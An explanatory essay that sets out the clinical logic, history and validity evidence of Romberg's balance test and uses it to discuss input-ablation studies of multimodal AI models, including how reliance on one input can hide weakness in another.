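# Romberg's test and the removal of inputs to diagnose multimodal AI systems

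## What Romberg's test is, and what it has to do with AI models

Romberg's test is a bedside examination of balance. A patient stands with feet together, first with eyes open and then with eyes closed. If the patient is steady at first but sways badly or falls once the eyes close, doctors usually conclude that proprioception, the sense of where the body's parts are, is impaired and that sight had been compensating. The test is named after Moritz Heinrich Romberg (1795–1873), a Berlin physician. Neurologists still use it, although some would like to retire it.

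Researchers use a similar-looking method, called input ablation, to study multimodal AI models, which take in more than one kind of input. They remove the images, text or sound and compare the model's behaviour with and without that input. Mostly they want to know what the model depends on, which is close to, but not quite, what a doctor wants to know about a patient's balance.

### The procedure

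StatPearls (2026), a reference work for clinicians, describes Romberg's test in two stages. The patient takes off their shoes and stands with feet together, arms at the sides or crossed in front. The examiner watches how much the body moves while the patient's eyes are open, then watches for a minute with the patient's eyes closed. A marked increase in sway, a foot moving in the direction of a fall, or an actual fall counts as a loss of balance. A teaching page from Ross University adds that the examiner should ask the patient to close their eyes only if they are stable with them open.

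The examiner stands close to catch the patient in case of a fall. The neurology journal ACNR advises examiners to have their arms ready before telling the patient to close their eyes. It also notes that the details of the test are not standardised. Examiners differ on shoes, foot position, how much sway is too much and how long to wait. LITFL's *Romberg Sign*, an entry on a medical teaching site, gives about 30 seconds, while StatPearls gives a minute.

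### Three senses and the part that combines them

Normal standing relies on vision, proprioception and the vestibular sense, which is the inner ear's sense of head movement and orientation (Halmágyi and Curthoys, 2021, *Vestibular contributions to the Romberg test*). Proprioceptive signals from the legs reach the brain through the dorsal columns, tracts of nerve fibres at the back of the spinal cord that also carry vibration and fine touch. The cerebellum, at the lower back of the brain, combines information from all three senses to keep the body upright.

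As a rule of thumb, a person needs two of the three senses to keep their balance. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) write in *Clinical Recognition of Sensory Ataxia and Cerebellar Ataxia* that a person with damage to two or more of the systems cannot keep their balance. The rule is crude, because a sense can fail partially and the nervous system can shift its reliance from one sense to another, but the classical reading of the test is based on little more than this rule.

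### Reading the result

Ataxia is the medical word for poor coordination and balance. Zhang and colleagues tabulate how healthy people and patients with two kinds of ataxia perform:

| Eyes open | Eyes closed | Classical reading |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | Normal |
| Steady | Unsteady | Sensory ataxia: lost sensory input, usually proprioception |
| Unsteady | Unsteady | Cerebellar ataxia: damage to the cerebellum |

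A healthy person sways slightly more with closed eyes but stays upright. A patient with sensory ataxia stands well with open eyes, because sight supplies the missing information, but loses balance when they close. Patients with cerebellar ataxia have trouble combining the signals and acting on them, so they are unsteady whether their eyes are open or closed. Zhang and colleagues add that these patients tend to tilt toward the diseased side.

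The sources disagree about what counts as a positive test. Zhang and colleagues count unsteadiness at either stage, so cerebellar patients test positive too. LITFL counts cerebellar ataxia as negative, and Anagnostou, Gamvroula and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Vestibular Romberg Test to Differentiate Somatosensory from Vestibular-Induced Disequilibrium*, state that this is not a test of the cerebellum. The narrower definition seems better, because the examiner learns from the change between the two stages, and a patient who was already unsteady at the first stage shows much less change.

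The table has no row for someone who is unsteady with eyes open and steady with them closed. One is hardly necessary in classical neurology, but AI models sometimes show the equivalent pattern, as described below.

### How an observation became a test

In the first half of the nineteenth century, several European physicians, including Marshall Hall, Romberg and Bernardus Brach, described patients who lost their balance in the dark (Lanska and Goetz, 2000, *Romberg's sign*). In 1836 Hall wrote of a man who walked safely when he watched the ground but stumbled without light. The man's feet were numb, and he told Hall, "I cannot tell in the dark where they are." In connection with Brach's 1840 paper, LITFL quotes a patient of his who had to watch every step and every stone.

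Hall and Brach left it as an observation. Romberg made it something a doctor could bring about on purpose, in a lit room, within a minute. "A simple experiment suffices to determine the fact", runs the English translation of his textbook, which Koehler, in *Tabes Dorsalis and the Romberg Test; Historical Aspects*, quotes at length. The patient shuts his eyes, begins to move from side to side, and falls unless someone supports him. This was a new way to examine a patient. Turner, in *Romberg's test no longer stands up*, notes that the test came before any formal neurological examination existed and that it broke new ground by requiring the doctor to give the patient an instruction. (Turner, as his title suggests, wants doctors to stop using it.)

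Romberg's patients had tabes dorsalis, a late form of syphilis that strips the insulating myelin from the dorsal columns and the nerve roots that feed them. The disease appears about 15 to 30 years after infection, and Romberg did not know that syphilis caused it. He blamed forced marches, damp camps, drink and debauchery, and he classified the disease as a paralysis. The French neurologist Guillaume Duchenne later doubted that these patients were weak and stressed their loss of coordination. According to *The Medical Kipling*, an article on syphilis and the test in Rudyard Kipling's work, Jean-Alfred Fournier firmly proposed syphilis as the cause only in 1875. Biological proof came in the twentieth century.

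For decades, doctors had a useful test for a disease whose cause they misunderstood. The test was still useful because a positive result shows that the fault lies somewhere along the route that carries proprioception, whatever damaged it. Romberg wrongly called the sign pathognomonic, meaning that it occurs in only one disease. Vitamin B12 deficiency can damage the same columns, and diabetes can damage the nerves that lead to them, so a patient with either may fall in the same way. A doctor who finds the sign today follows up with blood tests and further examination.

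### What a fall proves

The reasoning behind the test goes roughly like this:

1. A healthy person can stand with closed eyes, using proprioception and the vestibular sense.
2. This patient stands steadily with open eyes, so the cerebellum, the muscles and the available senses are together good enough when vision is among them.
3. Closing the eyes removes vision and leaves everything else as it was.
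4. The patient now sways or falls.
5. Therefore at least one of the remaining senses is doing less than it does in a healthy person, and vision had been covering for it.

The conclusion depends on step 1, which is easy to overlook because everyone knows it from their own body. If healthy people fell whenever they shut their eyes, a patient's fall would show only that standing requires sight. Because healthy people stay upright, a patient's fall is evidence about another sense. Romberg had a version of this control. He reported that he had never seen the sign in people with uncomplicated amaurosis (blindness with nothing else wrong), so loss of sight alone did not make them fall.

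Step 3 also needs some care. StatPearls describes the test as removing both the visual and the vestibular contributions to balance, but this is hard to accept, since the inner ear works just as well with the eyes shut. If closing the eyes also removed the vestibular contribution, a fall would have to come from a problem with proprioception. Because it doesn't, a weak inner ear could also be the cause. Anagnostou and colleagues, discussing patients with vestibular disorders, reproduce a letter that an anonymous physician sent to the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1952, describing how he pressed a hot facecloth to his face before shaving and, in the sudden dark, fell to the floor.

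The test's logic therefore shows only that the fault lies in "one of the remaining senses". Identifying that sense as proprioception takes further evidence about which weaknesses are common and how each shows itself, and how well the test locates the fault in practice has to be measured. The logic does support the idea that a weakness can be hidden. Turner observes that patients with serious sensory ataxia often reveal it in conversation, when they mention sitting down before pulling off a sweater or holding on to something while they wash their face. They have learned what happens when they cannot see, and they have adapted their daily lives to it. In ordinary light, an onlooker might notice very little.

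### Models with several inputs

A modality, or channel, is one kind of input, such as images, text, audio, or the joint readings of a robot. In outline, a multimodal model has an encoder for each modality, a shared model, and an output. An encoder converts raw data into lists of numbers that the shared model can process. An image encoder typically divides a picture into small patches and produces a list for each patch, while text enters as a list for each word or fragment of a word. The shared model, which in most current systems is a large language model, computes the output from all these lists together. A system that takes images and text as inputs is called a vision-language model if it outputs text, and a vision-language-action model if it outputs a robot's movements.

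In a comparison with the body, the encoders correspond to the sense organs and their nerves, the shared model to the cerebellum, and the answer or movement to the patient's posture. A faulty image encoder would then resemble a damaged sensory pathway, and a shared model that combines good inputs badly would resemble cerebellar disease. The comparison is loose, because the shared model is shaped by whatever regularities its training data contain. If the wording of a question usually reveals the answer, the model may learn to make little use of the picture even though its image encoder works well.

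Removing a channel is easier in a model than in a person. An experimenter can replace every video frame with a black one, replace the soundtrack with silence, or return a message that a sensor is unavailable. The experimenter can remove any channel, including those a doctor cannot switch off at the bedside.

### Is this channel used, or is another one weak?

An experimenter may remove a channel to find out whether the model uses it. If performance falls, the channel was contributing. An experimenter who suspects that a strong channel is hiding a weakness in another can instead remove the strong one and see how well the model performs with what remains. Doctors use Romberg's test to look for a hidden weakness in this way, not to find out whether people use their eyes. Most ablation studies of AI models, by contrast, test whether a channel is used.

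*ROMA* (2026) contains a typical study of use. ROMA is a system built on a language model that investigates objects by acting on them, for example by shaking or rotating them, and collecting sound, touch and force readings. Its developers made one sense at a time unavailable and left the rest of the process alone. Without audio, the system did clearly worse at working out what was inside an object, so it was using sound for this task, in which the rattle from shaking is informative. Removing force readings improved performance on the same kind of task. The neurologist's table doesn't include this case, in which a system does better without one of its senses. The developers had expected a decline and describe integrating force sensing as an open challenge.

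*Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) makes a broader comparison, covering ten models that take text, video and audio. It corrupted one input at a time, kept the other two clean, and recorded the normalised drop in accuracy. The drop was 22% on average for text, 7% for video, and 1% or less for audio. These figures measure reliance, meaning how much accuracy depends on one channel, in this case when the other two are intact. The small drop for audio is equally consistent with a model that can make nothing of sound and with one that processes sound competently but is asked questions that the text and video already settle. To tell these apart, one would have to apply Romberg's method by taking away the text or the video and testing what the model can do with the sound.

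Chen, Chakka and colleagues (2025) come closest to making the comparison with Romberg's test, in *Some Modalities are More Equal Than Others*. They selected 658 short video clips in which a single visible object produces the sound, such as a ringing church bell, and asked each model what was visible and what was audible. In a condition they call "eyes closed", they turned every frame black and kept the sound, and in one they call "ears shut", they kept the frames and removed the sound. They tested three open models (VideoLLaMA2, PandaGPT and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B) and Google's Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite, all since superseded.

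With black frames, most of the models became significantly worse at naming the sound, even though the sound had not changed. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models depend strongly on visual context to understand audio, which is a claim about which input the models use. By Romberg's reasoning, the same drop also suggests that the models are poor at processing sound and that the picture had been masking this. The silent condition makes that believable. Asked what they could hear in clips with no sound, Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite still scored 59.2% and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B 46.6%, evidently by inferring the sound from the picture, so the picture could make up for a good deal of weakness in processing sound.

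To conclude that a model whose score drops without the picture has poor audio processing, we need the equivalent of step 1, some reason to think that a healthy system would manage without the picture. Chen and colleagues begin with one such reason, which is that a blindfolded person can tell that birds are chirping. Their results offer another. VideoLLaMA2's score on the sound questions rose slightly when the frames were black, probably, they think, because part of its training used audio alone. This model is the closest thing in the experiment to a healthy control, though a steady score is reassuring only if it was good to begin with. The drop in the other models could also have a different cause. People close their eyes every day, but an entirely black video may be unlike anything in a model's training data, and such an unfamiliar input could disturb the output however good the audio processing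 is.

The two purposes can also require removing different channels. *MIRAGE* (2026) reports that multimodal models can describe images they were never given and can score highly on image benchmarks without the images. It warns that as models become better at reasoning in language, "their language abilities will mask deficiencies in other modalities". Language would then hide a weakness in the model, as eyesight does in the patient. Removing the image, as this work does, shows whether the model needed it for those questions. To find out how well the model can see, an evaluator would instead keep the image and remove the help that language provides, for example by rewriting questions whose wording gives away the answer. The evaluator could not remove the text altogether, because the model has to receive the question somehow. Romberg's test avoids this problem because hearing the instructions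 does not help the patient balance.

Performing just as well without an input can mean opposite things for a patient and a model. A patient who stays upright with closed eyes has passed, because it does not matter which senses keep a person standing. A model that keeps its score on an image test after the image is removed has, if anything, failed, because the test was supposed to measure what the model can get from images. The source of the answer matters a great deal when a model is reading an X-ray, for example.

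A single overall score hides which input a model is sensitive to. *Search-Based Testing of Modality Sensitivity in Vision Language Models* (2026) makes this point about robustness, the degree to which a model stays accurate when its inputs are disturbed. Two vision-language models may be equally robust overall while one is fragile to changes in the image and the other to changes in the text. The paper proposes comparing failure rates for disturbed images, disturbed text and both together. Similarly, doctors learn more from comparing how much a patient sways with eyes open and with eyes closed than from the average of the two.

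### An argument by analogy

No published method appears to apply Romberg's test to AI models, and the comparison made here is an argument that could be wrong. Chen and colleagues write about closed eyes, but they take the image from everyday experience with blindfolds and headphones. *MIRAGE* recommends ablation as a standard diagnostic and compares it to stress-testing software by disabling components.

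*Model Medicine* (Jeong, 2026) makes the broadest case for borrowing from medicine. It proposes a clinical discipline for AI models, with fifteen branches and its own classification of disorders. Jeong argues that a physician cannot see a patient's liver and an engineer cannot directly perceive why a model produces a falsehood, so both have to work from outward signs, tests and a catalogue of known conditions. The most developed part of the programme is a tool, adapted from the idea of brain imaging, for examining a model's internals. Romberg's test is simpler. It requires only that someone change an input and watch what happens, which a person without access to a model's internals could also do.

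Jeong's argument is a reason to try medical methods on AI models, but it does not show that any particular test will work on them, because in medicine the interpretation of each test had to be justified separately. Much of the support for Romberg's test came from autopsies. Romberg attended one at the Charité hospital in Berlin that showed the dorsal columns and nerve roots wasted away. In 1847 the physician Robert Bentley Todd wrote that he had predicted disease of the posterior columns in two patients who had kept much of their strength but lost their coordination, and that dissection had confirmed his prediction. Anyone who wants to read an ablation result as a sign of a weak channel will similarly need models in which the weak channel is already known by some means other than the ablation.

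## How well closing the eyes locates a balance fault

In patients, researchers can check Romberg's test against faults found by other means. Nerve conduction studies show whether the sensory nerves carry normal signals. To test the inner ear, examiners turn the patient's head quickly and record whether the eyes keep up, or they warm and cool the ear canal and compare the eye movements that follow (the caloric test). These comparisons suggest that closing the eyes can reveal that a sense is weak, but often not which one, and that it misses some weak senses altogether.

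### Two weak senses, one result

Experimenters can also create the fault themselves. *Effect of Moving Tactile Stimuli to Sole on Body Sway* cites an earlier experiment in which researchers numbed the soles of people's feet. The numbness increased sway only when the participants could not see. This directly demonstrates the test's logic, because the experimenters knew what the fault was and sight compensated for it.

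A weak inner ear can produce the same pattern. *Inertial Measurement Unit-Based Romberg Test for Assessing Adults With Vestibular Hypofunction* compared 31 adults with poor inner-ear function on one or both sides with 31 healthy adults. Body-worn sensors found no difference between the groups with eyes open. With eyes closed, the patients tended to move more at the head, pelvis and ankles, and the difference at the head remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. These patients had vestibular disease, though under the classical reading their result would have been attributed to a loss of proprioception. Romberg probably did not know that vestibular loss could have this effect, according to *The Romberg sign, unilateral vestibulopathy, cerebrovascular risk factors, and long-term mortality* (Berge, Goplen and colleagues, 2022).

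A steady stance with closed eyes also does not rule out an inner ear fault, because good proprioception is often enough to keep a patient steady on a firm floor. Wagner, Akinsola and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Vestibular Contributions to Age-Related Balance Impairment*, describe how this insensitivity led earlier researchers to try a harder version, the sharpened Romberg test, in which the patient stands heel to toe. But most older people fell during this test whether or not they had vestibular disease, so a fall did not distinguish the two groups.

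### What counts as positive

Current researchers also disagree about whether a cerebellar patient tests "positive". *The Dresden Protocol for Multidimensional Walking Assessment (DMWA) in Clinical Practice* uses the narrow definition, a loss of balance with eyes closed, and has patients stand with feet hip-width apart, which is easier than standing with feet together. A study of long COVID, *Disequilibrium, Rather than Postural Orthostatic Tachycardia Syndrome, Is the Primary Determinant*, counts the test as positive if the patient sways widely or falls with eyes open or closed.

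Time limits also vary. The long COVID study used a limit of 10 seconds, while Wagner and colleagues give a usual range of 15 to 60 seconds. Zhang and colleagues put the minimum for a normal result at 6 seconds with eyes closed. A patient who falls after 20 seconds would pass some of these tests and fail others.

Under the broad definition, a positive result can also come from a fault in the cerebellum or almost anything else that can make a person unsteady. The number of patients who "had a positive Romberg" may therefore mean different things in different papers.

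### Three ratios

A force platform measures sway that an examiner would otherwise judge by eye. Sensors under the plate track the centre of pressure, the point where the body's weight acts on the floor, and software calculates how far that point moves. Anagnostou and colleagues used a force platform to test whether sway could distinguish vestibular loss from proprioceptive loss. They say nobody had tested this for the version of Romberg's test that uses foam.

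The study included 39 patients with vestibular disease (32 on one side, 7 on both), 30 with pure sensory neuropathy (damage to the sensory nerves that spares the motor nerves), and 30 healthy people of similar age. Head-impulse and caloric tests had established the vestibular diagnoses, and nerve conduction studies had established the neuropathies. Everyone stood barefoot on a firm surface and on a foam pad 13 cm thick, with eyes open and with eyes closed, for 40 seconds in each of the four conditions. Foam gives way under the feet and makes the signals from the ankles and soles less reliable, so a person standing on it with closed eyes depends heavily on the inner ear.

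From the four recordings they calculated three ratios:

- **Romberg quotient:** sway on the firm surface with eyes closed, divided by sway on the firm surface with eyes open.
- **Vestibular Romberg quotient:** sway on foam with eyes closed, divided by sway on foam with eyes open.
- **Refined vestibular Romberg quotient:** sway on foam with eyes closed, divided by sway on the firm surface with eyes closed.

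They devised the refined quotient themselves. The table gives each group's median, with sway measured as the area of an ellipse that contains 90% of the centre-of-pressure positions.

| Ratio of sway areas | Healthy | Sensory neuropathy | Vestibular disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romberg quotient | 1.18 | 2.16 | 1.38 |
| Vestibular Romberg quotient | 1.55 | 1.86 | 1.78 |
| Refined vestibular Romberg quotient | 2.32 | 2.46 | 4.37 |

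The Romberg quotient was clearly higher in neuropathy patients, whose sway area about doubled when they closed their eyes, while vestibular patients had quotients much like those of healthy people. But individuals varied a lot. A quarter of the healthy group had quotients of 0.73 or lower, so they swayed over a smaller area with their eyes closed. A quarter of the neuropathy patients had quotients of 1.02 or lower, so closing their eyes barely increased their sway, if at all, and their quotients would not have distinguished them from healthy people.

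The vestibular Romberg quotient, which was supposed to identify the vestibular patients, did not differ significantly between any of the groups. The patients swayed more than healthy people in most conditions, but they already swayed more with their eyes open, and the quotient divides by eyes-open sway.

Suppose one person's sway rises from 4 to 8 when their eyes close, and another's rises from 10 to 20. Both have a quotient of 2, but the second person sways more with eyes open than the first does with eyes closed, and closing the eyes added 10 units of sway instead of 4. The quotient omits these differences, and the same kind of information is lost when researchers divide a model's score without an input by its score with it. Subtracting would show that sway increased by 4 in one person and 10 in the other, but a person who sways a lot for an unrelated reason could then appear to depend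 heavily on sight. Reporting both original measurements next to any ratio is safer.

### Why the refined quotient did better

The refined quotient divides sway on foam by sway on a firm floor, with the eyes closed in both measurements. A vestibular patient with closed eyes relies heavily on proprioception, and foam takes much of that away. A neuropathy patient has less proprioception to lose. This probably explains most of the result, but the denominator also matters. Neuropathy patients tend to sway a lot on a firm floor with closed eyes, which lowers their refined quotient. A large denominator hid the difference between the groups in the vestibular Romberg quotient, but here it helps to separate them.

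The refined quotient could also mislead when a patient has both neuropathy and a bad inner ear. If such a patient's sway with closed eyes rises from 10 on the firm floor to 25 on foam, the quotient is 2.5. That is close to the median for neuropathy and not far from the median for healthy people, although the patient is very unsteady on both surfaces. Anagnostou and colleagues chose patients with only one of the two faults, so their results do not show how often this happens.

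Good evidence links the refined quotient to the inner ear. Vestibular patients with weaker reflexes on the head-impulse test tended to have higher refined quotients, with correlations of −0.43 for sway area and −0.51 for forward-and-backward sway. This pattern would be less expected if the quotient measured only general unsteadiness.

Still, the quotient could not reliably sort individual patients. Anagnostou and colleagues report an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.751 for telling vestibular disease from neuropathy, which means that a randomly chosen vestibular patient would have a higher quotient than a randomly chosen neuropathy patient about three times in four. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. The middle half of the vestibular group ranged from 2.89 to 7.36 and the middle half of the neuropathy group from 1.67 to 4.00, so a patient who scored 3.5 could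 easily belong to either.

Anagnostou and colleagues conclude that the refined test can "reliably distinguish" the two conditions, which seems too strong for an AUC of 0.751. That was also the highest AUC among several sway measures in one group of patients, and the best of several usually looks a little worse in a new group. They do call for a trial on separate patients. The Romberg quotient and the refined quotient might work better together than either alone, since one was high in neuropathy and the other in vestibular disease, but the researchers evaluated each measure separately.

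They also did not formally measure eyesight. This matters because the reasoning behind the test depends on the patient seeing well. Someone with poor sight loses little by closing their eyes, so their Romberg quotient may stay low however weak their proprioception is.

Even the normal value of the quotient depends on who is being measured and how. *Sex and age differences of postural control in community-dwelling older adults* found that closing the eyes affected women less than men. Among the men, the quotient also changed depending on whether the researchers calculated it from the distance or the speed of sway.

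A smaller study found the same contrast between foam and firm ground. Mermelstein, Joffily and colleagues (2025), in *Romberg test in the 21st century*, recorded 6 healthy people and 18 patients with neuropathy or with vestibular loss on one or both sides. Greater sway on foam pointed to vestibular disease, while the neuropathy patients had more trouble on firm ground. Patients with vestibular loss on both sides swayed more than those with loss on one side, but the pattern was similar. The conference abstract describes a "clear differentiation" but doesn't give the size of any difference or an error rate. With so few patients, the study supports the direction of the larger study's result but little more.

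### Unsteadiness among dizzy patients

Clinics see a much wider mix of patients than these studies recruited. Berge and colleagues followed 1,561 people aged 18 to 75 who had come to a Norwegian hospital between 1992 and 2004 with dizziness that doctors suspected was vestibular. Each stood on a platform for a minute with eyes open and a minute with eyes closed. The researchers classed 357 people (22.9%) as unsteady because their centre of pressure travelled more than 895 mm with eyes open or more than 1,665 mm with eyes closed.

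Of the 1,326 patients with caloric results, 28.5% had a canal paresis, meaning one inner ear responded much more weakly than the other. These patients were no more likely to be unsteady than the rest (p = 0.46). Unsteadiness was associated with older age, diabetes, high blood pressure and heart disease. Over an average of 22 years, unsteady patients died at 1.44 times the rate of steady ones, after adjustment for age, sex and other illnesses (95% confidence interval 1.14 to 1.82). Canal paresis was not associated with earlier death. A doctor who blamed a dizzy patient's unsteadiness on the inner ear might therefore overlook something more serious.

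This is strong evidence against treating unsteadiness as a sign of one-sided vestibular damage in such a clinic. It is weaker evidence about Romberg's test, because Berge and colleagues grouped patients who were unsteady throughout with those who became unsteady only when they closed their eyes. The caloric measure also compares one ear with the other, so equal damage to both could look normal. Most of these patients had long-standing or intermittent symptoms, and the brain adapts to one-sided vestibular damage over time, so some had probably regained their balance even though the ear was still damaged.

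Foam does not remove the difficulty. Wagner and colleagues describe an American survey in which 34.5% of adults over 40 could not stand on foam with closed eyes for 20 seconds. The survey used this figure to estimate how common vestibular dysfunction is. A smaller study then checked a similar balance test against caloric results in 45 adults over 40 who had no symptoms. Balance was poor in 11 of the 20 with a weak caloric response (55%) and 9 of the 25 with a normal response (36%). If those figures are typical, failing the test raises the probability of a weak inner ear only modestly.

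Wagner and colleagues point out that the caloric test might be partly to blame, because it stimulates the ear far more slowly than ordinary head movements do and so could miss a weakness that matters for standing. Failing on foam still seems to identify people with a real problem. In the American survey, those who failed had more than six times the odds of having fallen in the previous year.

### Misleading a sense instead of removing it

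Closing the eyes removes visual information. Laboratories can also make a working sense provide wrong information, using a technique called sway-referencing. Normally, when a person leans forward, the angle at the ankle changes and the nerves there signal the lean. On a sway-referenced platform, a motor tilts the floor by the same amount as the body, so the ankle angle hardly changes and the nerves signal that the person is standing upright. Laboratories can do the same to sight by moving the surrounding walls with the person.

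The Sensory Organization Test, which Wagner and colleagues describe in detail, combines these manipulations in six conditions.

| Condition | Vision | Floor | Senses left undisturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Eyes open, walls still | Still | Vision, proprioception, vestibular |
| 2 | Eyes closed | Still | Proprioception, vestibular |
| 3 | Eyes open, walls move with body | Still | Proprioception, vestibular |
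| 4 | Eyes open, walls still | Moves with body | Vision, vestibular |
| 5 | Eyes closed | Moves with body | Vestibular |
| 6 | Eyes open, walls move with body | Moves with body | Vestibular |

Conditions 1 and 2 amount to Romberg's test on a platform. Condition 5 resembles standing on foam with closed eyes. Clinics often use foam because it needs no motor, but foam makes the signal from the feet less precise, whereas the moving platform makes it false. Conditions 5 and 6 leave only the vestibular sense undisturbed, so a person who had simply lost sight and proprioception should find them about equally hard.

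Several studies have found that older adults do worse in condition 6, with misleading vision, than in condition 5, with no vision. Wagner and colleagues take this as a sign that ageing makes it harder to disregard a sense that conflicts with the others, which is a problem with combining the senses and not with the inner ear. The evidence is mixed, as two earlier studies found condition 5 harder or more revealing for older people. But if the interpretation is right, closing someone's eyes would never expose this weakness, because it removes vision instead of making it conflict with the other senses.

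Even with this equipment, clinicians cannot always locate the fault. The Sensory Organization Test detects a vestibular lesion in only about half of the people known to have one. Healthy older people and people with brain diseases can also do badly in conditions 5 and 6.

### Weights that add up to one

Behind these results is a process called sensory reweighting, in which the nervous system changes how much it relies on each sense. Robert Peterka's *Sensorimotor integration in human postural control* (2002) describes it with a feedback model. The body is an upright pole that would fall without correction. The brain combines three estimates of how far it is leaning and, after a short delay, the muscles push back. Each sense has a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to 1:

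W(vision) + W(vestibular) + W(proprioception) = 1

When the eyes close, the visual weight becomes 0, so the other two must add up to 1. As a made-up example, suppose a person's weights are 0.3 for vision, 0.5 for proprioception and 0.2 for the vestibular sense. The last two add up to only 0.7, so at least one has to rise. The proprioceptive weight might rise to 0.7 and the vestibular weight to 0.3.

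When the eyes close, the inner ear and the nerves of the legs go on working as before, but the brain starts to use them differently. A patient might fall because a remaining sense is poor, or because the brain doesn't rely enough on a good one. This complicates the argument for reading a fall as a sign of a weak sense, which rests on the assumption that closing the eyes "leaves everything else as it was".

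The requirement that the weights add up to 1 is part of how Peterka set up the model, so the sum by itself is not a discovery. The discovery is in how people change their weights, and researchers measure this by tilting the floor. The three senses measure lean against different things: the vestibular sense against gravity, proprioception against the floor, and vision against the room. If the body leans by an angle *b* while the floor tilts by *f* and the eyes are closed, the combined estimate is

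W(vestibular) × *b* + W(proprioception) × (*b* − *f*)

which simplifies to *b* − W(proprioception) × *f*, because the two weights add up to 1. The muscles push the body towards the position where this estimate is zero. So if we ignore delays and momentum, a person with a proprioceptive weight of 0.5 will lean about 2 degrees when the floor tilts by 4. Someone with a weight of 1 will lean with the floor all the way. In practice researchers fit the full model, delays included, to several minutes of small, unpredictable tilts.

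The formula also helps explain why misleading information can be worse than none. On a sway-referenced floor, *f* always equals *b*, so proprioception contributes nothing to the estimate but keeps its share of the weight. If the vestibular weight is 0.3, a 2-degree lean registers as 0.6 degrees, and the correction is too weak until the brain shifts weight to the inner ear.

Peterka tested healthy people and people with severe vestibular loss on both sides. As the floor's tilt grew from half a degree to 8 degrees, the healthy participants relied more on the vestibular sense, which makes sense because following a steep tilt would tip a person over. Those with vestibular loss could not make this change.

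Later experiments found that disturbing one sense can change how people use another. Hwang, Agada and colleagues (2014), in *Dynamic Reweighting of Three Modalities for Sensor Fusion*, disturbed all three senses at once in ten healthy young people. When the visual disturbance grew, participants relied less on vision, and their response to Achilles tendon vibration, which stimulates proprioception, also changed. *Triceps Surae Ia Proprioceptive Weighting in Postural Control During Quiet Stance* also used vibration and found that people gave more weight to proprioception from the calf muscles as soon as they could not see, though the size of the change varied greatly between people. An earlier team found the opposite with slower vibration, which may have been too weak to stimulate those muscles properly.

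### Vestibular loss and Parkinson's disease

Feller, Peterka and Horak (2019), in *Sensory Re-weighting for Postural Control in Parkinson's Disease*, asked whether a brain disease could damage reweighting itself. They tested eight people with Parkinson's disease, on and off the drug levodopa, and eight healthy people of similar age. The participants stood with their eyes closed on a floor that tilted over a range of 1, 2 or 4 degrees.

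All the groups reduced their proprioceptive weight as the tilts grew, and neither the disease nor the drug had a significant overall effect on the weights. But between the 1-degree and 2-degree tilts, patients off medication changed their proprioceptive weight less than the healthy group did (p = 0.038), though they changed it just as much between 2 and 4 degrees. Feller and colleagues suggest that people with Parkinson's disease have trouble detecting small changes in proprioception, so they adjust only when a change is large enough to notice.

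Vestibular loss has a much bigger effect. In earlier experiments that Feller and colleagues use for comparison, people who had lost vestibular function on both sides had a proprioceptive weight of 1 with their eyes closed, however the floor moved. People with loss on one side could still reduce the weight, but it averaged 0.28 higher than in healthy people. This helps explain why Romberg's test misses so many vestibular patients. The examiner's floor is level and still, so a person who follows it completely will stand up straight.

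In a harder trial, Feller and colleagues had participants stand with closed eyes on a still floor for a minute before the floor suddenly began to move with their sway. Two of the eight healthy people fell on all three attempts, as did three of the eight patients on medication and four of the eight off it. Researchers generally find normal inner ears in Parkinson's disease, so a vestibular fault is an unlikely cause. Feller and colleagues think that the patients can switch to relying more on the vestibular sense, but do so too slowly to avoid falling. The difference between two people and four is too small to prove this. Better support comes from earlier work in which people with Parkinson's disease fell more than healthy people on their first attempt at each sensory condition but did nearly as well by the third.

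The tilting-floor results leave out this period of adjustment, because Feller and colleagues discarded about the first 44 seconds of each run to measure people only after their responses had settled. A bedside Romberg test is often over in 30 seconds. It therefore tests the adjustment together with the senses, and a patient with healthy nerves and ears could in principle fail because they adjust slowly. Repeating the test might help distinguish slow adjustment from numb feet, since only slow adjustment should improve with practice, but none of these studies tried that as a diagnostic method.

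### Sudden darkness and long-term blindness

People who have been blind since early life have had years to adjust. In *Sensory reweighting for postural stability in individuals with low vision and blindness*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2025) tested 74 university students: 19 with normal sight, 36 with low vision and 19 who were blind. Both visually impaired groups had lost sight at birth or early in life. The students stood on firm ground and on foam, with their eyes open and with a lightproof mask on.

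As expected, the mask did not make the blind students less steady on firm ground. They were as steady as the sighted students wearing the mask, and they seemed to rely mainly on proprioception. Foam made them considerably less steady, and Li and colleagues write that it affected them more than the other groups. Their platform measurements don't really support that comparison, because foam increased sway in all three groups and the difference between groups in its effect was far from significant (p = 0.64 for the length of the sway path).

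The students with low vision had the most trouble when they lost visual information. Li and colleagues suggest that these students' remaining sight was too poor to keep them stable but good enough that they kept depending on it, so they adjusted less to using their other senses. The experiment does not test that explanation directly. If it is correct, a person with a little sight can be less prepared for darkness than a person with none.

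The sway measurements may also understate how hard some of these people were working to stay upright. Li and colleagues recorded muscle activity and found that the students tensed opposing muscles around the ankle more when they stood on foam. Peterka found that some people with vestibular loss held themselves more stiffly than healthy people did. Stiffening reduces sway without improving any sense, so two people with the same reading on a platform may be keeping their balance in different ways.

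This study seems to weaken Romberg's own control, which was that people with uncomplicated blindness do not show the sign. People who have been blind for years may have learned to stand without sight, whereas his patients with tabes had only just closed their eyes. A fairer comparison is a healthy sighted person who has also just closed their eyes.

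## Ways to remove an input from a model and score the change

Researchers can train a model with an input and remove the input only during testing, which is like testing people who have just closed their eyes. They can also train a second model that never receives the input, which is like testing people who have long been blind. The two experiments answer different questions, so their results can seem to contradict each other.

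### Test-time removal and retraining

Removing an input at test time leaves the trained model unchanged, so it shows whether that particular model uses the input. Retraining without the input shows how well a model of that kind can learn to do the task without it, which suggests whether the task needs it.

Gat, Schwartz and Schwing (2021), in *Perceptual Score*, did both with SocialIQ, a dataset of videos of social situations. The model receives a video, a question about it and a proposed answer, and has to decide whether the answer is correct. Always giving the more common verdict would score 57.1%. A model with all three inputs scored 67.4%, and it fell to 64.4% when it received the wrong videos, so it was using the video a little. Gat and colleagues then trained a classifier on the proposed answers alone, and it scored 68.7%, so a model hardly needs the video to do the task as this dataset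 poses it. Correct answers tended to sound positive and incorrect ones negative, and an off-the-shelf sentiment-analysis tool scored 66.7% without any training on the task.

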